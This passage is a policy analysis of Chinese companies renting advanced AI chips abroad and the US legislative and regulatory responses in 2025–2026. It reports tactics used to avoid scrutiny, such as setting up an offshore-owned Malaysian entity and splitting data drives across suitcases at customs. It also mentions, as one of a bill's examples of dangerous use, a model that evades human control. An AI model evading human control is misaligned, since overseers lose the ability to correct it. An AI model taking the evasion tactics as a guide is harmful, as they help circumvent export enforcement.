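In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, the GAO accepted that the planned repeal of the diffusion rule was unfinished and not yet open to review. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress, because it was final, applied to everyone and changed companies' obligations. The GAO contrasted this with a temporary pause in penalties for missed student-loan payments, which had not needed to go to Congress because borrowers still owed the money, whereas BIS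 had set aside the diffusion rule's licensing and reporting duties altogether.

The GAO also said that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until BIS repealed it. The law firm Pillsbury agreed, writing that no legally valid action had excused companies from complying. Under this reading, a company still needed a licence to send H100s to a Malaysian cloud company, though in practice it could rely on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement. Holland & Knight expected the decision to have little effect because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, and Baker McKenzie told exporters that nothing had changed for them.

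BIS ended most of this uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when it formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. It kept some parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The table shows the status of the main provisions before and after the repeal.

| Provision | May 2025 to November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips sent to China and other D:5 countries | In force | In force |
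| Licence for chips sent to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates | In force | In force |
| Headquarters test for the most powerful chips | In force, but BIS did not confirm this until May 2026 | In force |
| Worldwide licence requirement and country caps | In the regulations, but BIS did not enforce them | Repealed |
| Control on model weights | In the regulations, but BIS did not enforce it | Repealed |

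## How Chinese companies leased chips abroad in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies were leasing advanced AI chips abroad in clusters of thousands or tens of thousands, mostly in Southeast Asia. Two independent estimates put the total at roughly 670,000 and 1 million H100 equivalents, equal to between a third and a little over half of the computing power inside China. The Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal or Reuters first reported almost everything publicly known about individual leases, mostly from anonymous sources. Company documents confirm only small parts of this reporting.

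### Hard drives flown to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article based partly on unnamed sources involved in the trips. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the company probably rented about 2,400 chips.

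The engineers carried the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing it and adjusting the training program, since large changes would be difficult once the data had left China. They came home with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. That was at most about a hundredth of what they had taken out, so a finished model is much easier to move than its training data.

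The company had first used this data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also divided the drives among four suitcases, instead of putting them all in one as they had on an earlier trip, to avoid suspicion at customs.

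Since such rentals were generally legal, the company seems to have been hiding mainly from chip suppliers, which could refuse to sell to the data centre. The arrangement would also have made it harder for BIS to learn who was training the model. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that officials had been "consistently concerned" about remote access. Nvidia's representative argued that running the world's cloud services on American infrastructure rather than foreign competitors' was good for national and economic security.

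Chinese demand was already affecting the Malaysian market. A Beijing company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. In March and April 2025 Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in all of 2024. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million in a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease out. Ooi said the fund had persuaded him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

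### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

According to the Wall Street Journal's November 2025 report on INF Tech, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. PC Gamer recounts that Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. The chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer writes that they made their way to China.

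Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware, though two of its details look suspicious. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, but Inspur's minority stake did not put Aivres on the list too. Indosat also bought the servers only after it had secured its Shanghai customer, so it knew who would use them.

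### Tencent's contracts with Datasection

Tencent uses B200 chips in Japan that belong to Datasection, a company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. Datasection keeps the chips in a data centre near Osaka and rents out their computing power, according to Benzinga (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report of December 2025.

The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the contracts identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Tan attributes all 15,000 chips to Tencent, but the newspaper's wording suggests it has fewer. The figure of 540 million TPP for Tencent's cluster is therefore a maximum.

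Datasection has not confirmed who the customer is. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told the financial magazine Barron's, according to Asianet Newsable. A person familiar with the matter told Barron's that Tencent was a client of Datasection's centres in Japan and Australia.

Datasection planned a Sydney cluster of 10,000 B300s, a later Blackwell model, in 1,250 servers. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Ishihara said it was for one of the world's largest cloud providers. If Barron's source is right, that provider may well be Tencent.

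### ByteDance in Norway and Malaysia

The best-documented lease is in Norway, because the operator, a British cloud company called Nscale, wanted to sell shares in New York and had to file papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its draft registration includes the agreement for a $105 million loan that paid for 2,304 B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord. The agreement refers to a cloud contract with a Singaporean company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

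Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary and that ByteDance used the Norwegian centre to access chips it could not buy in China (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*).

Spring accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, or 73%, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's largest customer, unnamed in the prospectus, provided about $73 million, or 52% of a much larger revenue.

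ByteDance's plans in Malaysia were many times larger. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing a total of 36,000 B200s. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani had only about $100 million worth at the time, according to Reuters' summary of the report. A company that small could hardly buy so many chips unless a customer like ByteDance had already committed to using them.

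The report on Aolani cited people familiar with the plans. An Aolani spokesperson told Reuters that the company fully followed the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Nvidia had no objection to the cluster and considered it consistent with US export controls, and BIS had also accepted it, at least for the time being. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia.

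### Tencent's lease from Oracle

Some of the largest leases were with American companies. In 2026 Tencent signed a five-year contract with Oracle for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centres. The Financial Times revealed the deal in October, citing people familiar with it, and put its value at about $7 billion, with roughly 30% paid in advance. It was Tencent's largest overseas lease from an American cloud company, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026).

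If Tencent could use every chip for all five years, the price would be:

$7,000,000,000 ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

That is slightly below the lowest advertised price for an H100 in April 2026, even though some of Oracle's chips may be newer and much faster. Tencent probably got such a low price because it promised to pay for so many chips for so long.

Tencent also planned to lease about 6,000 GB300s from Nscale in Indonesia. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), the Financial Times reported at the start of December 2026 that this was part of about $3 billion in agreements between Nscale and Chinese companies, including ByteDance. The agreements were at different stages, and Nscale faced a review under the new American rule, as EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing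 Agreements* (2026) explains. Some of the chips may therefore never reach their intended customers.

### Comparing the sizes of the leases

These clusters contain different chips, so their sizes are easier to compare in TPP or H100 equivalents. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, against 15,832 for an H100. For ByteDance's cluster in Norway:

2,304 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million TPP

83,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 5,200 H100s

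The planned cluster in Malaysia would be more than 15 times as large:

36,000 × 36,000 ≈ 1,296 million TPP

1,296,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 81,900 H100s

At their theoretical peak, those 36,000 chips could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model, 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, in about two weeks. Tan's point that INF Tech has far too few chips to train a frontier model does not apply to a cluster this size.

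| Customer and operator | Location | Chips | Million TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, from Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 83 | 5,200 |
| ByteDance, from Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | 83 | 5,200 |
| Tencent, from Nscale (planned) | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 360 | 22,700 |
| Tencent, from Datasection | Japan | Up to 15,000 B200s | Up to 540 | Up to 34,100 |
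| ByteDance, from Aolani (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 | 81,900 |
| Tencent, from Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model unknown | 1,580 to 3,600 | 100,000 to 227,000 |

The GB300 figures use Patel and colleagues' calculation that about 13,200 of these chips would fill a country cap of 790 million TPP. The Oracle range runs from a cluster of only H100s to one of only B200s. All six leases are far above the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule.

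The leases in the table total between 250,000 and 375,000 H100 equivalents, if Tencent has all of Datasection's chips and the operators carry out their plans. The true total is almost certainly higher, since the table leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance's rentals from Oracle and any leases journalists have not discovered.

### Estimates of the total

There is no official count of how much computing power cloud companies rent to Chinese customers. The companies do not publish this information, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that all four major American providers declined to share it. The article therefore estimates the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random from a plausible range to produce a spread of possible totals.

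ChinaTalk's simulation included ranges for dedicated clusters in Southeast Asia. The most uncertain was for a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The simulation added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median was about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is largely guesswork, as is the amount rented from small cloud companies, which ChinaTalk describes as the least understood part of the market.

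King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked for upper and lower limits on the amount rented. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that leading chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then chips set aside for American AI laboratories, which left 11 million. Further adjustments reduced the limit to about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach it only by renting every chip on the market, which is implausible.

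King's lower limit of 670,000 comes from adding up press reports of Chinese rentals. King thought the real figure was probably near this limit if the reports were accurate, so the two studies are closer than King's wide range suggests. Both depend heavily on the same kinds of press reports, so a mistake about one large lease would affect both.

The chips inside China include imports from before the controls tightened, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies designed. The table compares ChinaTalk's estimates for each group with the rental estimates and with OpenAI.

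| Computing power | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely by Chinese companies (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Rented remotely by Chinese companies (King) | About 670,000 | Up to 9,000,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legally imported chips in China | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips in China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
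| OpenAI | About 1,700,000 | |

By ChinaTalk's figures, the chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. Renting chips abroad increases the computing power available to Chinese companies by 56%, to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a seventh of the worldwide total for the leading designers' chips. A separate ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing Chinese models would need for training and for answering users. The agreement gives the figure some support, but Corvino's estimate depends heavily on the share of chips working at any moment, which he put at 20%. Changing that share by one percentage point changes his total by about 186,000.

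The research group Epoch AI thinks smuggling was more common. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China unlawfully by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its *Geopolitics of AI* describes the median as roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million.

Epoch AI calculated the figure for OpenAI by converting the electrical capacity the company disclosed into H100 equivalents. By this measure, OpenAI alone had almost as much computing power as ChinaTalk found in all of China, and considerably more than all Chinese companies together rented abroad. OpenAI also rents computing power, and its main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A company can therefore build frontier models on rented chips if it can get enough of them in one place and keep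 them.

These comparisons use H100 equivalents based on theoretical speed, with the B200 counting as about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's figures and slightly less in TPP. They overstate the performance of Chinese chips if, as ChinaTalk suspects, those chips do not always perform as advertised. A rented Blackwell chip with Nvidia's software and support may also be more useful to a developer than several Huawei chips with the same combined theoretical speed, so renting probably matters more than its share of the total suggests.

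### Models trained on rented chips

Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao are the models most clearly linked to chips abroad. According to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that both companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Techzine reported that training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

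A data-centre operator in Singapore said, "It's an obvious choice to come here," in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced. The operator added that the best models needed the best chips and that the arrangement was legal.

The timing suggests that restricting one chip in China pushed training abroad, where companies could rent better ones. Some versions of Qwen and Doubao may still have been trained in China, since the Financial Times' sources did not say what proportion of the training and experiments took place elsewhere.

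Smaller developers relied on rented chips too. The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a model from the start-up Moonshot AI (summarised in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). After the November 2026 rule, Moonshot warned that losing access to computing power abroad could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, fell behind schedule on its next leading model. The reports rely on insiders, and the companies had an interest in emphasising the damage, but the delays are consistent with the other evidence that both companies depended on foreign data centres.

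Tencent's executives said the company would use new computing power first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models, then to run them, and that its cloud business might later rent some of it out. Tencent signed the Oracle contract too recently for the chips to have contributed much to the Hunyuan models available by late 2026.

ChinaTalk is more doubtful about training abroad, arguing that network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using their rented chips for large-scale training. A reader objected in the comments that the delay between China and a foreign data centre hardly matters. This seems right, because the engineers who flew their data to Malaysia did not need a fast connection to China to train a model there. But the rented chips are spread over many data centres, so 1 million H100 equivalents are less useful for training than they would be in a single cluster.

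### Inference, recommendation and data that stays in China

Chinese companies also use foreign chips to answer customers' questions and run other services. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian cluster for research outside China and to meet growing demand for AI from customers worldwide, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The company had more than a dozen AI apps by then. But companies do not publish how they divide rented chips between training, inference and recommendation systems such as the one that chooses TikTok videos.

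That division matters for the controls because the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems. Corvino's demand-side study leaves open how much computing power recommendation and surveillance need. Its largest category of inference is businesses using AI models through their own programs, and Corvino assumed that Chinese demand for this was about 40% of the American level. Most of that demand would be inside China, so a company might serve it with chips at home and keep its rented chips abroad for training.

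Chinese law encourages such a division. Companies need official clearance to export data that the government considers important or large amounts of personal information. The reader who disputed ChinaTalk's argument about delays thought limits on exporting user data were probably a bigger barrier to training abroad.

A Chinese developer can train a general model abroad on public text and images, then bring it home and adjust it with a Chinese bank's customer records or a hospital's files, which would be much harder to send to Malaysia. Adjusting the model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so the data rules do not remove the main reason to rent. The rules also give companies a reason to run models for Chinese users on chips in China and for foreign customers on chips abroad.

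### Leasing in late 2026

Chinese companies rented even more chips abroad when they began to expect new restrictions. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in early November 2026 Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The companies feared that a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to limit remote access (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

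BIS issued its rule later that month, and the companies renting the most chips began to revise their budgets. One source told Reuters that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Two others said Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes, and Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. None of the three companies responded to Reuters' questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

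The companies had not decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the rule. The same sources said Chinese manufacturers could not make enough chips to replace the foreign ones, and three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

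## The 2026 debate in Congress over restricting remote access

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for renting advanced chips as well as for exporting them. Lawmakers of both parties argued that Chinese companies should not be able to rent chips they are barred from buying. Industry groups and some foreign governments objected to giving BIS such broad power over cloud services. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December, by which time BIS had restricted large rentals abroad through its own rule. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department.

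### How the Remote Access Security Act would work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to that list. Its definition has four parts:

- A foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction.
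- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Under this definition, BIS could control a rental without calling it an export, because no chip has to move or change owner. The data centre's owner and location do not matter either. A chip in Virginia is already under US jurisdiction, and the foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to an Nvidia chip in Malaysia. BIS could require a licence before a Beijing company rented either one.

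The bill could not restrict any rental until BIS issued rules on which items needed a licence for remote access and how it would review applications, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Those rules could cover only large clusters of AI chips rented by Chinese companies, or they could go well beyond chips, because the bill also applies to software and technology. For example, BIS could require a licence to use controlled encryption software online, although it decided in 2014 that such use was not an export of the software.

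The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any rules it planned, including the risk they addressed and their possible effect on the economy, but it would not need the committees' approval.

Some clauses mention providing remote access as well as remote access itself, so BIS could place duties on the customer, the cloud company or both. Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the compliance work by verifying that their buyers and end users are either unrestricted or licensed.

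The bill extends the penalties in the 2018 act to remote access without adding new fines or prison terms. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction. If BIS treated a lease like Tencent's $7 billion contract with Oracle as one transaction, the maximum would be $14 billion. A person who wilfully breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. BIS could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them, which could put a cloud company out of the AI business.

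The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is an odd standard for a deliberate act like renting chips, but it may be meant to reach providers that carelessly fail to check their customers. The definition also preserves the existing standard for criminal cases, so prosecutors would have to prove the same state of mind as before.

### The House vote

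Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill in April 2025 as a successor to the one that stalled in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month.

The full House considered the bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The debate lasted about 14 minutes, and all 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act* shows that all four members who spoke supported the bill, so the debate does not include the opponents' reasons.

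The supporters disagreed about how the gap had arisen. Lawler blamed laws written before cloud computing became important. Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, also blamed President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. He called the rule imperfect but said its repeal had left no "clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access.

The House text covers foreign persons of every nationality, although BIS could limit its rules to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington state, told the House that the bill covered people from those four countries, but only the Senate's version is limited to them.

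### The narrower Senate bill

Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced the Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on 17 December 2025. It has the same aim as the House version but gives BIS less discretion.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
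| Items covered | Anything under the 2018 act's jurisdiction | Items on BIS's control list |
| Services covered | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Required risk | Using the item "could pose" a serious risk | Using the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration of the authority | No limit | Ten years |

The Senate bill includes a headquarters test, so ByteDance could not avoid the controls by renting chips through its Singaporean subsidiary Spring.

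The difference in required risk could matter a good deal. The Senate bill's examples of dangerous uses include offensive cyber operations, surveillance designed to undermine human rights, and training a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction or that evades human control. It would be hard to show that training INF Tech's models for finance and science had already "demonstrated" a serious risk. Under the House bill, BIS could act on a risk that had not yet materialised. But the Senate's list of examples is not complete, so BIS could argue that commercial training also counts as a dangerous use.

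*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, 2025) suggests a fairly broad reading of the bill. In its main example, a Chinese firm wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, and the Commerce Department can require a licence if it decides the access is a security risk.

Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In March 2026 Latham & Watkins thought the House bill had "a fair chance" of becoming law eventually. The lobbying group FDD Action endorsed both bills in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). However, PolicySoup's page tracking the House bill, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists nothing after its referral to the committee. By early December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal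 (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Unless the Senate acts before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters of the Remote Access Security Act will have to reintroduce it, as they did in 2025.

### Whether BIS needed a new law

McCormick argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign companies trained models on American chips remotely. This is broadly right for chips in the United States, because supplying an American data centre is not an export. It is overstated for chips abroad, because BIS could already attach conditions to export licences, and in November 2026 it used its existing powers to restrict large rentals.

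The act would still have given BIS authority over remote access itself, letting it directly regulate contracts between operators abroad and their customers, even if the operators had owned the chips for years. BIS would not have had to wait for a new shipment or rely on what a chip seller knew about an operator's future customers.

### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a much more modest measure. Their Cloud Security Act would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. American privacy law generally prohibits the companies from giving the government a customer's content or records. This creates a legal risk for companies that want to report suspicious customers, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce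 Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

Gottheimer formally introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 30 June. It went to the Judiciary Committee, which handles privacy law, because it would amend the federal law on disclosing stored communications.

Reporting would be voluntary, and a company has little commercial reason to report a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars. The bill also would not make any rental unlawful, so if Oracle had reported Tencent's lease, the Commerce Department would have gained no new power to stop it. Reports could be more useful against customers that hide their ownership, because the provider may notice suspicious payments or logins before the government does.

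Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identities, but the announcement describes a voluntary scheme. His description is closer to an earlier draft by Gottheimer, dated January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That draft would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules making American IaaS providers verify all their foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies about any linked to specified foreign entities. Like the department's own 2024 proposal, it would have allowed a ban on a customer only for malicious cyber activity.

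### Licences to sell H200s to China

Three days after the House vote, BIS published a rule that made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, but under the new rule it considers applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

The rule's KYC condition, meant to prevent unauthorised remote access, applies only to the licensed chips and does not limit what the recipient rents elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore apply for a licence to buy H200s and, until November 2026, also lease the more powerful B200s in Malaysia without a licence.

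The policy has led to few sales. The government granted licences in May, but less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest.

Those figures support the case for restricting rentals. The United States has used its control over chip exports as a bargaining tool with Beijing, and Tan writes that Chinese access to better chips abroad weakens that tool. If Chinese companies could not rent B200s, they would presumably want H200s more. But demand for H200s may also be weak because Beijing has pressed its technology companies to use Chinese chips and was reportedly considering its own limits on imports.

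Opponents of rental controls can cite the same policy. The administration hoped that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and renting chips to them serves that purpose too. Opponents can also argue that if a Chinese company may own an H200 in Shanghai, it should be allowed to rent one in Singapore, where the provider can switch it off. This argument is much weaker for the B200, which BIS does not allow Chinese companies to buy.

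Critics of the H200 policy wanted to tighten both routes. Senate Democrats used Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September to press for votes on chip bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said President Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", and Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law. A White House spokesperson replied that Democrats had let critical technology flow overseas under President Biden.

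### Is it inconsistent to ban sales but allow rentals?

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, summed up the most common argument for the bill in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The chip controls are meant to limit China's military and surveillance capabilities, and a model trained on rented chips can add to those capabilities as much as one trained on chips the developer owns. Tan notes that the cloud offers the same chips the Pentagon uses in automated targeting projects.

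The counterargument is that a company renting chips, unlike one that owns them, cannot take them apart, put them in a weapon or keep them if relations with the United States get worse. The Biden administration knew that Chinese companies rented chips but did not require licences for this, which Tan takes as a sign that officials did not consider the threat imminent.

That reply is fairly good for inference, since a customer that loses access to the chips can no longer run its model on them, but it is weak for training, since a developer can take the finished model home, as the engineers who flew to Malaysia did in 2025.

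Now that the Financial Times has revealed Tencent's lease from Oracle, it is hard to maintain the doubts that Tan also reports about the scale of individual rentals.

The inconsistency alone does not show that Congress should restrict rentals, because the government could also remove it by allowing more sales, as BIS partly did with the H200. The case for restricting rentals depends on whether the original ban on sales does more good than harm.

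### Do rentals give the United States leverage?

Some opponents of an early ban see an advantage in renting because it leaves the chips under someone else's control. If Chinese AI became more dangerous, the United States could quickly reduce China's AI capacity by ending remote access. Tan describes this as a lever that the government can pull only once. If it acts too soon, it gives up the threat for a small immediate gain and encourages Beijing to stop relying on American chips.

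Supporters of controls reply that the leverage is worth little if nobody uses it. Cutting off access would not take back the models that Chinese companies have already trained, so each year of delay reduces its effect. They also argue that allowing rentals weakens the leverage the United States gets from licensing chip sales. One way to satisfy both sides would be to pass the Remote Access Security Act but not use it immediately. Tan suggests that the authority alone could serve as a threat in negotiations.

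Such a threat also gives customers time to prepare, as they did in early November 2026, when they rushed to secure chips in foreign data centres. Contracts signed in such a rush may protect customers if new rules apply only to future shipments, but they do not if the government can later order the provider to end them.

China can retaliate as well. In 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Partly in response to this rule and partly in response to American tariffs, China's commerce ministry imposed sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended the subsidiary rule and the rare-earth controls for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, by Tan's figure, and American defence companies need them. Supporters of cloud controls can argue from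 the same episode that the United States needs something to offer next time, since it got access to rare earths partly by offering to suspend its own rule.

### Can the United States watch what customers do?

Chinese use of American clouds may also help US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Officials might learn how advanced a Chinese developer's models are, or whether it works for the Chinese military. Under a ban, they would lose this source of information. Tan considers the value of such intelligence an open question and advises lawmakers to assess it before they act.

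The argument applies at most to part of the market. Oracle is an American company, so the US government could probably seek information about Tencent's use of its chips. To get such information about Datasection in Japan or Indosat in Indonesia, it would have to rely on the companies' cooperation, their governments or spying. Cloud companies also generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to. Customers can also take precautions, such as doing their most sensitive work on chips in China.

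Supporters of the act also respond that a licence requirement would itself give BIS information, because applicants would have to say who wanted the chips and why. It would cover foreign providers as well as American ones, if they obeyed it.

### Would restrictions help Huawei and foreign clouds?

Nvidia contends that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers using American technology. Moving programs written for Nvidia chips to Huawei's takes time and money, so a company that rents Nvidia chips is likely to keep wanting them. On this view, a ban would give Chinese chip makers the customers they need to improve.

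Supporters of a ban counter that Chinese developers use American chips to catch up with American AI companies, then compete with them for customers around the world, perhaps at lower prices. Both arguments can be true, since Alibaba can depend on Nvidia for chips while competing with OpenAI for users. A ban would reduce Nvidia's sales but might protect American AI developers.

Nvidia's warning was partly right, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance planned to move some of their spending to Chinese suppliers after the November 2026 rule. But Reuters' sources did not expect those suppliers to make up the shortfall, which is the result supporters of controls intended. How long the shortfall lasts will depend on how quickly Huawei and other Chinese companies can increase production.

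Some analysts think foreign data-centre operators might also switch to Chinese chips if Nvidia chips came with a duty to investigate every customer. Tan doubts that many could switch soon, because China has a severe shortage of chips for export. The risk is greater in the longer term. Southeast Asia's market for data-centre space is likely to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, and countries that turned to Chinese chips might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

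Chinese customers could also leave American cloud companies for European or Asian ones. This would matter less under the Remote Access Security Act than under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, because the act would also cover, for example, a Malaysian company's Nvidia chips. A customer would have to find a provider whose chips the act doesn't cover, or one willing to violate it.

### Would demand move to data centres in the United States?

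If the government restricted only foreign rentals, Chinese companies could rent chips inside the United States instead. Tan calls foreign and domestic rentals two separate loopholes and argues for closing them together. Moolenaar said in June 2026 that China was "actively trying to get backdoor access to U.S. data centers". There is little public evidence for this, and the clearest example is a 2024 report that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

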